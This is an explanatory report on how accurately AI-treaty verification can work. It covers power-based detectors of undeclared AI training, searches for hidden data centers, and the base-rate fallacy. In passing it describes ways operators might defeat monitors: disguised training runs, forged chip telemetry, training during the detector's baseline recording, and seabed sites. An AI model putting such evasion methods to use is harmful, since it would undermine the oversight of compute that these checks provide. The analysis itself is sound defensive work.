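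### Recognizing permitted work instead

Better detection of disguises can lead to more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari give no false positive rates for the rebuilt classifiers in the tests that left out a disguise, so readers can't tell whether the reported detection rates came with more false alarms.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two of the classifiers from the recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp published and applied them to new recordings from an H200. The classifier built without disguised runs wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts, and it missed one disguised run completely. The classifier built with disguised runs caught that run but also flagged every prompt-reading window as training.

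The 100% isn't a fair estimate of the original detector's false positive rate. Kimpson sampled the current more slowly, used a very small AI model, and had only one run of prompt reading. The rebuilt method also reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%. But the result shows that adding disguises to the data can cause a classifier to mislabel a whole category of innocent work as training.

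Kimpson also tested a detector that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what its chip will do, the inspectors record that work, and the detector flags anything that looks different. It caught at least 99.9% of windows containing hidden training across five kinds of disguise. It falsely flagged 0.6% of windows of text generation and 0.1% of windows from an idle chip. In a continuous test, where an alarm required three flagged windows out of five, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

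These results are impressive, but the test didn't include the kind of disguise that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary, undeclared non-AI programs, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That would be fine under an agreement that required operators to declare everything, but it would make the detector useless in a commercial cloud, where customers start new programs all the time.

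### How much the samples can prove

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If its false positive rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent innocent cases without an alarm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Drug companies face the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use this "rule of 3" to set an upper limit on the risk, with 95% confidence.

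Gargiulo and Kulp made 420 recordings of workloads other than training, of which 170 were inference and 250 were non-AI work. Even if their detector had classified all 420 correctly, the test could only have shown that the false positive rate was below about 0.7%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 non-training cases with no false alarms.

Even the 0.7% limit assumes that the recordings are independent, but they are ten repeats each of 42 workloads. If the detector treats all ten repeats of a workload alike, there are only 42 independent cases and the limit is about 7%. For inference alone, there are 17 AI models and the limit is about 16%. Making 30,000 five-second recordings of one chip would take less than two days, but finding 30,000 innocent workloads that differ as much as those of real customers would be much harder.

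The cases must also be separate from those used to set up the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp set their extra rule's threshold so that the rule would add no false alarms on the ordinary recordings. They point out that the absence of new false alarms on those recordings is therefore guaranteed and proves nothing. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, the rule did add false alarms.

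Rahman and Tajdari measured a false positive rate of 3.06% on more than 12,000 innocent windows. These came from at most 537 runs, so the rate is less certain than it would be if every window were independent. If the classifier were either right or wrong about an entire run, the data would be compatible with a rate from about 2% to 5%. The range would be wider still if the classifier also treated repeated runs of the same program alike.

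For continuous monitoring, the same rule applies to hours instead of cases. The detector Kimpson tested raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but this part of the test lasted only 28.5 minutes. The upper limit on its false alarm rate is therefore 6.3 an hour, so the test can't rule out about 150 false alarms a day from one chip.

Precision raises a separate problem. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, meaning that nearly all of the windows their classifier flagged really were training. This depends on how much training was in the test data, which can be estimated from the published rates:

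training windows / other windows = (precision / (1 − precision)) × (false positive rate / detection rate)

The first factor is 0.9739/0.0261, or about 37.3, and the second is 0.0306/0.989, or about 0.031. Their product is about 1.15 training windows for each non-training window, so about 54% of the test windows were training. The accuracy figure fits a somewhat higher share, closer to the 62% of runs that were training.

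A data set like this is useful to a researcher because it provides plenty of examples of both training and non-training windows. But a real group of chips could have a very different mix. If only 1% of its windows were training, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of about 25%. A company that does a lot of lawful training would have a much higher share of training windows, but most of the correct detections would be of training it is allowed to do. The 97.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how many alarms would be violations.

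### Whether the readings can be trusted

The results from built-in readings hold only if the readings are genuine. This is a reasonable assumption for a cloud customer, because the customer controls the programs on a rented machine but the cloud provider controls the machine. An operator that owns its chips could send false readings to the monitor. The classifier's false negative rate on those chips could then reach 100%, however good the classifier was.

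Current chips offer little protection against tampering with their readings. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Even the H100 has no built-in log sealed against tampering.

Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an operator would require three guarantees from the hardware. The monitoring program must be able to read the chip's sensors without interference. The chip must sign the readings with a secret key, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the monitor or resend old ones. The machine must also prove that it is running the real monitoring program, since an operator could otherwise substitute one that labels everything as inference.

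Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that secure ways of reading the sensors, and monitoring software that can prove it is genuine, do not exist yet. The 98.9% detection rate therefore describes what monitoring an untrusted owner might achieve on future hardware.

An external probe avoids this dependence on the chip, because the inspectors own the probe and can protect it. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that probing requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence at the site. They used one probe for one chip, and at that ratio a site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes.

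An outside measurement could also check the built-in readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by one desktop chip with the power its computer drew from the wall. For ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported matched about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, which showed up on the wall meter but not in the chip's readings. This is one reason to combine several kinds of evidence.

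Monfared and colleagues tried a different approach for cases where neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted. Their system sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is already busy. They present this as a rough indication of activity, and it doesn't distinguish training from other work.

Inspectors also have to trust the recordings they use to set up a detector. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trains during the recording of its permitted work, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted. It may then miss later violations without raising any unusual alarms, so a quiet detector isn't necessarily a working one. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recording and later run known training on the chip to check that it triggers an alarm. The known training should closely resemble permitted work, because a damaged detector can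 still recognize more obvious training.

### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and the two studies with current probes used one. The 390-chip violation would need 49 eight-chip servers, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

Large runs are probably easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange their corrections to the model at every step, which adds distinctive traffic and regular pauses. In the tests that left out a family of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips, compared with an average of about 94% on one chip when the operator had no inside knowledge. But the result for several chips comes from only four families of disguises on single servers. Before the classifier had any examples of disguises across several chips, its detection rate for one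 of them was as low as 71%.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains how the training signal should grow with the number of chips. A single Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, drew about 370 watts, and the rhythm of the training steps changed that by only a few watts. In a large run, all the chips calculate together and then pause together, so the swing in power grows in proportion to their number, N. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so they grow only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the ratio of the swing to this kind of noise would therefore be 100 times higher than with one.

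They then tested whether a single power meter for a whole facility could find this rhythm. The detector looks for a regular cycle, usually about one per second, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected training in at least 96% of five-minute observations of undisguised training, at a false positive rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, which is far less demanding than putting a fast probe on every chip.

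The best disguise found hid 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Most of the runs it missed would have escaped detection however long the detector ran, because their observations provided too little evidence to accumulate. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computation.

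However, all of the facility's power data were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to invent a model of inference and haven't checked it against a real service. The 1% false positive rate holds only if innocent work at a real facility looks like that model.

A meter can detect a regular cycle, but training isn't the only possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues mention that large batches of inference, groups of servers that only process prompts, and the chips' own power controls could also cause false alarms. A facility might also be allowed to run small training jobs, and the meter would detect their cycles too. Watching for longer wouldn't help in these cases, because the cycle would continue for as long as the permitted work did.

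Different hardware could change the results too. None of these studies tested chips from AMD or Huawei, or the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Rahman and Tajdari leave trying their approach with similar readings from such chips for future work. Equipment that smooths a data center's demand on the electricity grid could weaken the rhythm before it reaches the meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their test on a real multi-chip system with an external meter, but as of October 2026 they didn't have the hardware.

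## Measuring errors in the search for hidden facilities

Researchers who test detectors on known chips can check each answer about a computing job. People searching for hidden facilities examine buildings instead, and have no list of correct answers to check against. They can count false alarms by visiting the buildings they flag, if the owner or the government lets them in, but they have no direct way to count the facilities they miss.

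Far fewer measurements exist for hidden facilities than for known chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as violations get smaller. Its evidence comes mainly from building statistics and equipment specifications, plus one small test of an image classifier.

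### What a data center looks like from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less to identify the data center features. The small fans on some chillers are usually visible only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters.

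These rules of thumb come mostly from American sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and may not hold elsewhere. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations may be indoors because of the heat.

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so imaging a million square kilometers once would cost at least $15 million. Epoch AI usually starts from a lead instead. For example, its staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, looked through images of the county for newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. This worked well, but it gives little evidence of how many sites they would find without a lead.

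Clouds also cause misses. The US national laboratory ORNL notes that they cover more than half of the globe at any time. If each image had a 50% chance of being clear, a single image of every site would leave about half of the sites hidden, however good the analyst was. Taking five images of each would reduce that to about 3%, provided the weather was independent each time. In places that are cloudy for months, getting a clear image would take longer.

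An ordinary image often shows equipment without showing whether it is running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts judged that one building was operating because its moving fans had left colored marks in the image. Thermal images give more direct evidence that a site is active. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes the heat from rooftop chillers, substations and cooling plants as visible from orbit. But many other kinds of industry also produce heat, and SatVu, which sells thermal images, plans to use them to monitor steel and cement works as well, according to DataCentreNews UK.

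Searchers who can get electricity records look for a large load that stays nearly constant day and night, because most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others. However, an AI data center's load isn't always flat. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) simulated data centers using records of 98,000 computing jobs and 44 million requests to language models. Power for inference followed a strong daily pattern because users are more active at some times of day. Adding jobs that could wait made the total smoother, since they filled the quiet periods. A detector that flagged only flat loads would therefore miss some AI data centers. A site used only for training has no public users, so its load would probably depend less on the time of day. The simulation left out cooling and on-site batteries,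 which also affect what a utility's meter records.

Once searchers have found a site, they must estimate its size to decide whether it exceeds the limit. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity by counting and measuring its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. If a site is near the legal limit, a mistake like this could cause a false alarm or a missed violation.

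### How the signals weaken with size

Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including the rest of the server. The table summarizes their analysis of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from above | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Very large load, though some cryptocurrency mines use more |
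| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | Stands out to a utility, but resembles mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Similar to a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to a very large number of businesses |

The clue to a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is a cooling tower on a small building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller data centers lack this clue. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American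 commercial buildings have.

Other sensors don't solve the problem. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across and view a building from the side, but they show only its exterior, and a country can refuse to let them in. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still find most openly built sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. This agrees fairly well with the judgments of Scher and colleagues. The 390 H100s needed for the treaty violation would draw about 0.4 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records would probably not reveal a site that small unless an insider or another source told the searchers where to look.

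Large data centers usually have conspicuous cooling equipment, but Amazon's standard design is an exception. Epoch AI reports that it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring of construction projects, describes missing early work on a planned 40-megawatt data center near Glasgow. It had reported no visible clearing at the site, but its analysts later found in their archive that builders had cleared the land in January 2026 and put up the first structures by June 24. The site covered much less ground than most 40-megawatt projects, so the early work fell below SynMax's detection threshold. SynMax already knew about the project, and as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to hide it. A search that started without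 the location might have taken longer to notice the construction.

### One classifier and four misses

The main measurement behind the 10,000-chip figure comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its test. It missed the only four sites in the sample below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

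So the detection rate was 100% above 10 megawatts and 0% below it. But neither figure is precise. The reasoning behind the "rule of 3" also gives the lowest detection rate reasonably compatible with finding every site in a test. This limit is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30, and 97% for 100. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites in Clymer's test, so any of these limits could apply to their 100%.

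The 0% detection rate is based on four sites. A detector that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. If the four sites are typical of small data centers, the result is compatible with any detection rate up to about 53%.

The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is a convenient place to divide the sample, but the drop in performance could come anywhere in that range or be gradual. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

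The classifier's false positive rate is not reported. Its four misses show that it didn't flag every building, but it could still have flagged many that weren't hidden facilities. In a search of a million buildings, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

A test that uses labeled images can include only data centers that people have already found, because somebody must know that a building is a data center to label it as one. These are probably easier to find than the ones still undiscovered.

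### Innocent lookalikes

A false positive rate depends on which innocent buildings are in the test. A classifier might reject every house and still flag most cryptocurrency mines. The most useful test would include many buildings that searchers are likely to mistake for a hidden facility.

| Lookalike | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Data centers above 10 MW, worldwide | 335–1,325 |
| Data centers above 0.1 MW, worldwide | 10,000–30,000 |
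| Cryptocurrency mines, United States | 137 identified |
| Mid-size commercial electricity customers, United States | Millions |

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim published the two data center estimates in 2023. The range for sites above 10 megawatts is a 70% confidence interval, and they thought it was probably too low because their sources left out many Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves. It is also out of date, because many of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI now lists have opened since 2023. Those 96 have a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing hardware. For comparison, a commercial database described by Bordelon (2026) on Princeton University Library's website contains more than 13,000 data centers of all sizes, including cryptocurrency sites.

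Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to mistake for AI data centers because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. The 137 American mines have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average, and the largest use up to 500. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also have large, continuous loads. Cold stores, supermarkets, hospitals and telephone exchanges have continuous loads of about one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten give no separate counts for these.

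An ordinary data center may be the hardest case. Its cooling, generators and substation are real, and it differs from an AI training cluster only in the type of chip inside. Neither satellite images nor the size of its electricity bill can show which type it uses.

Inspectors could plausibly visit every data center above 10 megawatts, even if there are now several thousand. They couldn't visit every business that uses as much electricity as 100 AI chips, so to find a cluster that small, they would have to rule out nearly all candidates from a distance, using signals that barely distinguish them.

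### The sites that nobody has found

Searchers know how many hidden sites they have found, but not how many exist. If they find five, their detection rate could be 100% or 5%.

Epoch AI's data center catalog suggests how hard it is to find facilities even when most owners aren't hiding them. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the catalog began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world total. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

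The 46% figure shouldn't be treated as a detection rate, because Epoch AI hasn't looked for much of what is missing. It gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The rise from 15% to 46% in about a year suggests that the early figure reflected how much work the staff had done more than how well the sites were hidden. The width of the interval also matters, since Epoch AI has to estimate the total amount of AI computing in the world.

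Four sites rank in Epoch AI's top five for both power and computing capacity, and they average about 0.93 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the other sites are similar, a rough estimate is that the 96 sites hold about 16 million H100-equivalents and about 19 million are elsewhere. Given the confidence interval, the number elsewhere could be anywhere from 4 million to 38 million. Nearly all of these are probably in ordinary company data centers, but a hidden site with 100,000 would be only about 0.5% of the 19 million.

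### Comparing chips made with chips located

Counting chips is one way to set an upper limit on what a search has missed. An analyst estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have made, then subtracts the broken ones and those at known sites. The remainder is the largest number that could be in hidden facilities. Unlike a search, this method can show that chips are unaccounted for without locating them.

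Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

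Ownership of AI computing capacity is fairly concentrated, which makes the search easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* says it has no definitive breakdown of the "Other" category, which would include any unknown owner.

The million-chip limit has a serious weakness. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not their use. If a company bought chips openly and put some of them in an undeclared site, those chips would still be among the 15.7 million. The limit holds only if every chip with a known owner is also at a known site. Even then, a million chips would be enough for about 2,500 clusters of 390 chips each.

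Errors in the count matter as much as they do for nuclear material. To notice 100,000 missing chips out of 20.2 million, with the same 90% detection and 1% false alarm probabilities, inspectors would need a count whose error has a standard deviation of at most about 28,000 chips, or 0.14% of the total. To notice 10,000 missing chips, the limit would be 0.014%. Outsiders can't get close to that precision. Epoch AI's chip ownership totals come mainly from manufacturers' revenue, reported average prices and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*.

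Chips can also appear to be missing for innocent reasons. Epoch AI assumes, when it lacks better information, that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. So at any time, many chips are on ships, in warehouses or waiting for a building to be finished. Others have failed or been replaced. If accountants treated all of these as suspicious, they would raise a false alarm every time they counted.

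Counting chips by serial number would be much more accurate than estimating their number from revenue. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible for new chips because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, searchers would only have to look for chips sold before the tracking began. The agreement would still start with an uncertain number of these older chips unaccounted for, and would need some other way to reduce that number.

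### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

For data centers, two teams would search the same country without sharing their results. If the first team finds n₁ sites, the second finds n₂, and m sites are on both lists, the estimated total is:

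N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team uses satellite images and finds 60 sites, another uses electricity records and finds 50, and 30 sites appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80 different sites, so about 20 remain undetected. The overlap also gives an estimate of each team's detection rate. The satellite team found 30 of the 50 sites on the electricity team's list, or 60%, and the electricity team found 30 of the 60 on the satellite team's list, or 50%.

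Chance affects the overlap, so the estimate is uncertain. In this example, a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 84 to 115 sites, so between 4 and 35 remain undetected. Missing 4 sites and missing 35 could be very different situations for a treaty body.

The method also assumes that a site found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is usually wrong, because large sites are easier for both teams to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, and they are physically separate sources of evidence. But a site's size affects both. In the following invented country, the two searches are independent among large sites and among small ones, but not overall:

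| | Large sites | Small sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Satellite team finds | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Electricity team finds | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Both teams find | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 123 |

The teams have found 117 different sites. With all sites combined, the formula gives an estimate of only about 6 remaining, but the true number is 83. This underestimate is dangerous because it makes the search look nearly complete.

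Estimating the large and small sites separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for small sites depends on a single site that both teams found. With two such sites, the estimate would have been 50, and with none, the formula would have divided by zero. The method is therefore least reliable for small sites, where the monitoring body needs it most.

Some sites may have no realistic chance of appearing on either list, and capture-recapture can't count them. Adding 20 such sites to the example would leave every number in the formula unchanged. The method estimates only how many sites the two teams could have found but didn't.

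False alarms have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If the satellite team in the first example also listed 10 cryptocurrency mines, its total would rise to 70 and the estimate to 117. The teams therefore need to check their findings before comparing them.

Existing catalogs aren't suitable for this calculation without further work. Epoch AI finds some of its sites through news reports and other organizations' databases, so comparing its list with one of those databases would overstate the overlap and underestimate the total. Two teams would have to start from separate evidence and agree not to look at each other's sources.

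### Blind trials

Organizers can measure the detection rate more directly by testing searchers on sites whose locations the organizers already know. They choose several areas, some with data centers and some without, and remove labels from the maps. The searchers receive the same kinds of images and electricity records they would have in a real search. The organizers then count how many data centers the searchers find and how many other buildings they wrongly flag.

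The areas without data centers are essential for measuring false alarms, and they should contain mines, cold stores and factories. Searchers also shouldn't know how many sites to expect. If they know an area contains exactly five, they will keep searching until they have five.

A trial needs enough sites of each size. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, searchers would have to find 29 of 29 sites, or 45 of 46. Finding all 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalog would show a detection rate of at least 97%, but only for sites of that kind, which range from just under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. The result would not apply to a site with 390 chips. Many of the cataloged sites have also been in the news, so experienced analysts would recognize them. For a test at about one megawatt, the organizers could use university computing centers and small commercial data centers,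 although many of those contain few AI chips.

The start of a treaty would be a good time for a trial. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter monitoring through countries' own declarations. Before a country declared its sites, the other side could write down the sites it had found and seal the list. If the country then declared 200 sites and 150 of them were on the sealed list, the searchers would have found 75% of the declared sites. Any site on the sealed list that the country hadn't declared would be either a false alarm or a hidden facility, and inspectors would have to visit it to find out which. An intelligence service might refuse to take part, since opening the list would show how much it knew.

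None of these trials includes a site whose owner is really trying to hide it, so their detection rates are best treated as upper limits.

### What concealment does to the rates

Nobody has published a measured detection rate for deliberately hidden AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but a search couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. So their 10,000-chip limit applies to owners who aren't trying to avoid attention.

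Concealment would also make capture-recapture less reliable. An owner who hides a site from one search will probably try to hide it from the other, so hidden sites would behave like the small sites in the table above and the estimated total would be too low. Searchers might respond by investigating weaker signs, such as any unexplained source of heat. That could raise the detection rate but would also bring in more innocent lookalikes, just as adding disguised training to a classifier's examples caused it to flag innocent work.

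In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined in detail whether a country could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company operates some commercially.

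They found the chance of detection depends heavily on the stage of the project. Once an underwater site is running, ordinary satellite images and radar can't show it directly, and thermal satellites would probably miss it in most open coastal waters. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its electrical equipment from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so microphones could produce false alarms. Confirming that the source was a data center would probably require a closer look with sonar.

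Construction is much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Satellites can track these ships. Maintenance would create more chances to detect the site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A seabed cluster six times that size would need frequent repairs or an enormous number of spare parts. Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced government could do it at great cost, but that secret sites on land are a more likely problem.

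These are all estimates from physics and engineering, and some are very rough. The calculated loudness of the site, for instance, could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction, a factor of about 30 in acoustic power. But the difference between stages affects the detection rate of any search. If a country finished a site before monitoring began, searchers would have missed the period when it was easiest to find, and their detection rate would be lower than in a trial that included construction. Archived satellite images and shipping records could recover some of that evidence, as SynMax's archive did for the site near Glasgow.

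## Why most alarms would be false when violations are rare

An official who receives an alarm wants to know its precision, which is the probability that an alarm reflects a real violation. The error rates give the probability of an alarm when there is a violation and when there isn't. To calculate the precision from these, the official also needs the base rate, which is how common violations are.

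### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule converts the chance of an alarm given a violation into the chance of a violation given an alarm, and we can derive it by counting. Suppose a detector examines N cases. Let b be the base rate of violations, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate.

1. There are bN violations. The detector flags a share d of them, giving bdN real alarms.
2. There are (1 − b)N innocent cases. The detector flags a share f of them, giving (1 − b)fN false alarms.
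3. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested on known chips had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. Suppose a monitoring body uses it only on clusters whose operators have declared that they don't train models, so any training is a violation. Suppose also that the classifier gives one answer per case, with the same error rates. For every million cases, the results would be:

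| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 494,500 | 15,300 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 98,900 | 27,540 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,890 | 30,294 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 989 | 30,569 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |

When violations are already uncommon and become rarer, the number of real alarms falls proportionally, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all cases were already innocent. If 1 in 10,000 cases is a violation, there are about 310 false alarms for every real one.

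Catching more violations would hardly help. With a detection rate of 100%, the precision in the last row would rise from 0.32% to 0.33%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, bd must equal (1 − b)f, so:

f = bd / (1 − b) = 0.0001 × 0.989 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001

The false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, roughly 310 times lower than the measured rate. For 90% of alarms to be real, it would have to be about 1 in 91,000.

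The same rule is easier to apply using odds. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, d/f, which is how many times more probable an alarm is if there is a violation than if there is none. Here the ratio is 0.989/0.0306, or about 32. That makes an alarm strong evidence, but it raises the odds of a violation to only about 32 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 in 310.

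### The same problem in computer security

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to software that monitors computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare its target is.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 1 record in 50,000 would then be part of a break-in. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, detection software that caught every one of these records could wrongly flag no more than 1 harmless record in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than the ability to recognize attacks, limit how useful such software can be. Several systems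 tested by then had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although some that searched for known attacks came close to the target.

The problem remained two decades later. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most published false positive rates were around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Erbacher calculated that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift to check the false alarms from one detector. This assumes that every wrongly flagged packet of data needs a separate five-minute investigation, so grouping related alarms would mean far fewer analysts.

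Real alert records also show very low precision. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million alerts collected over four years at an American supercomputing center. Its security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected to successful attacks.

Some detectors have much lower false positive rates. *Hopper* (2021) describes a system for detecting attackers who move between a company's computers. On 15 months of login records, it caught 94.5% of realistic attack scenarios with a false positive rate of 0.12%. That is about 25 times lower than the training classifier's rate, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, still only about 7% of alarms would be true.

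Another response is to accept low precision and make each alarm take very little work to check. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that searched 370 million emails for messages that trick a particular employee into giving up a password. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms. The system considered only emails in which somebody had clicked a link (about 2 million), ranked those clicks by how suspicious they were, and limited alerts to about ten a day. It caught 17 of the 19 known attack campaigns, with a false positive rate of 0.004%.

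Well under 1% of those alerts were real attacks, but one analyst could review a month of them in under 15 minutes. The analyst could dismiss 98% of them in about two seconds each by glancing at the sender, subject and link. A monitoring body could copy the ranking and the daily limit, but it could not clear a suspicious data center that quickly. The detection rate of 17 out of 19 may also be too favorable, because the researchers found some of the attacks with earlier versions of their own detector.

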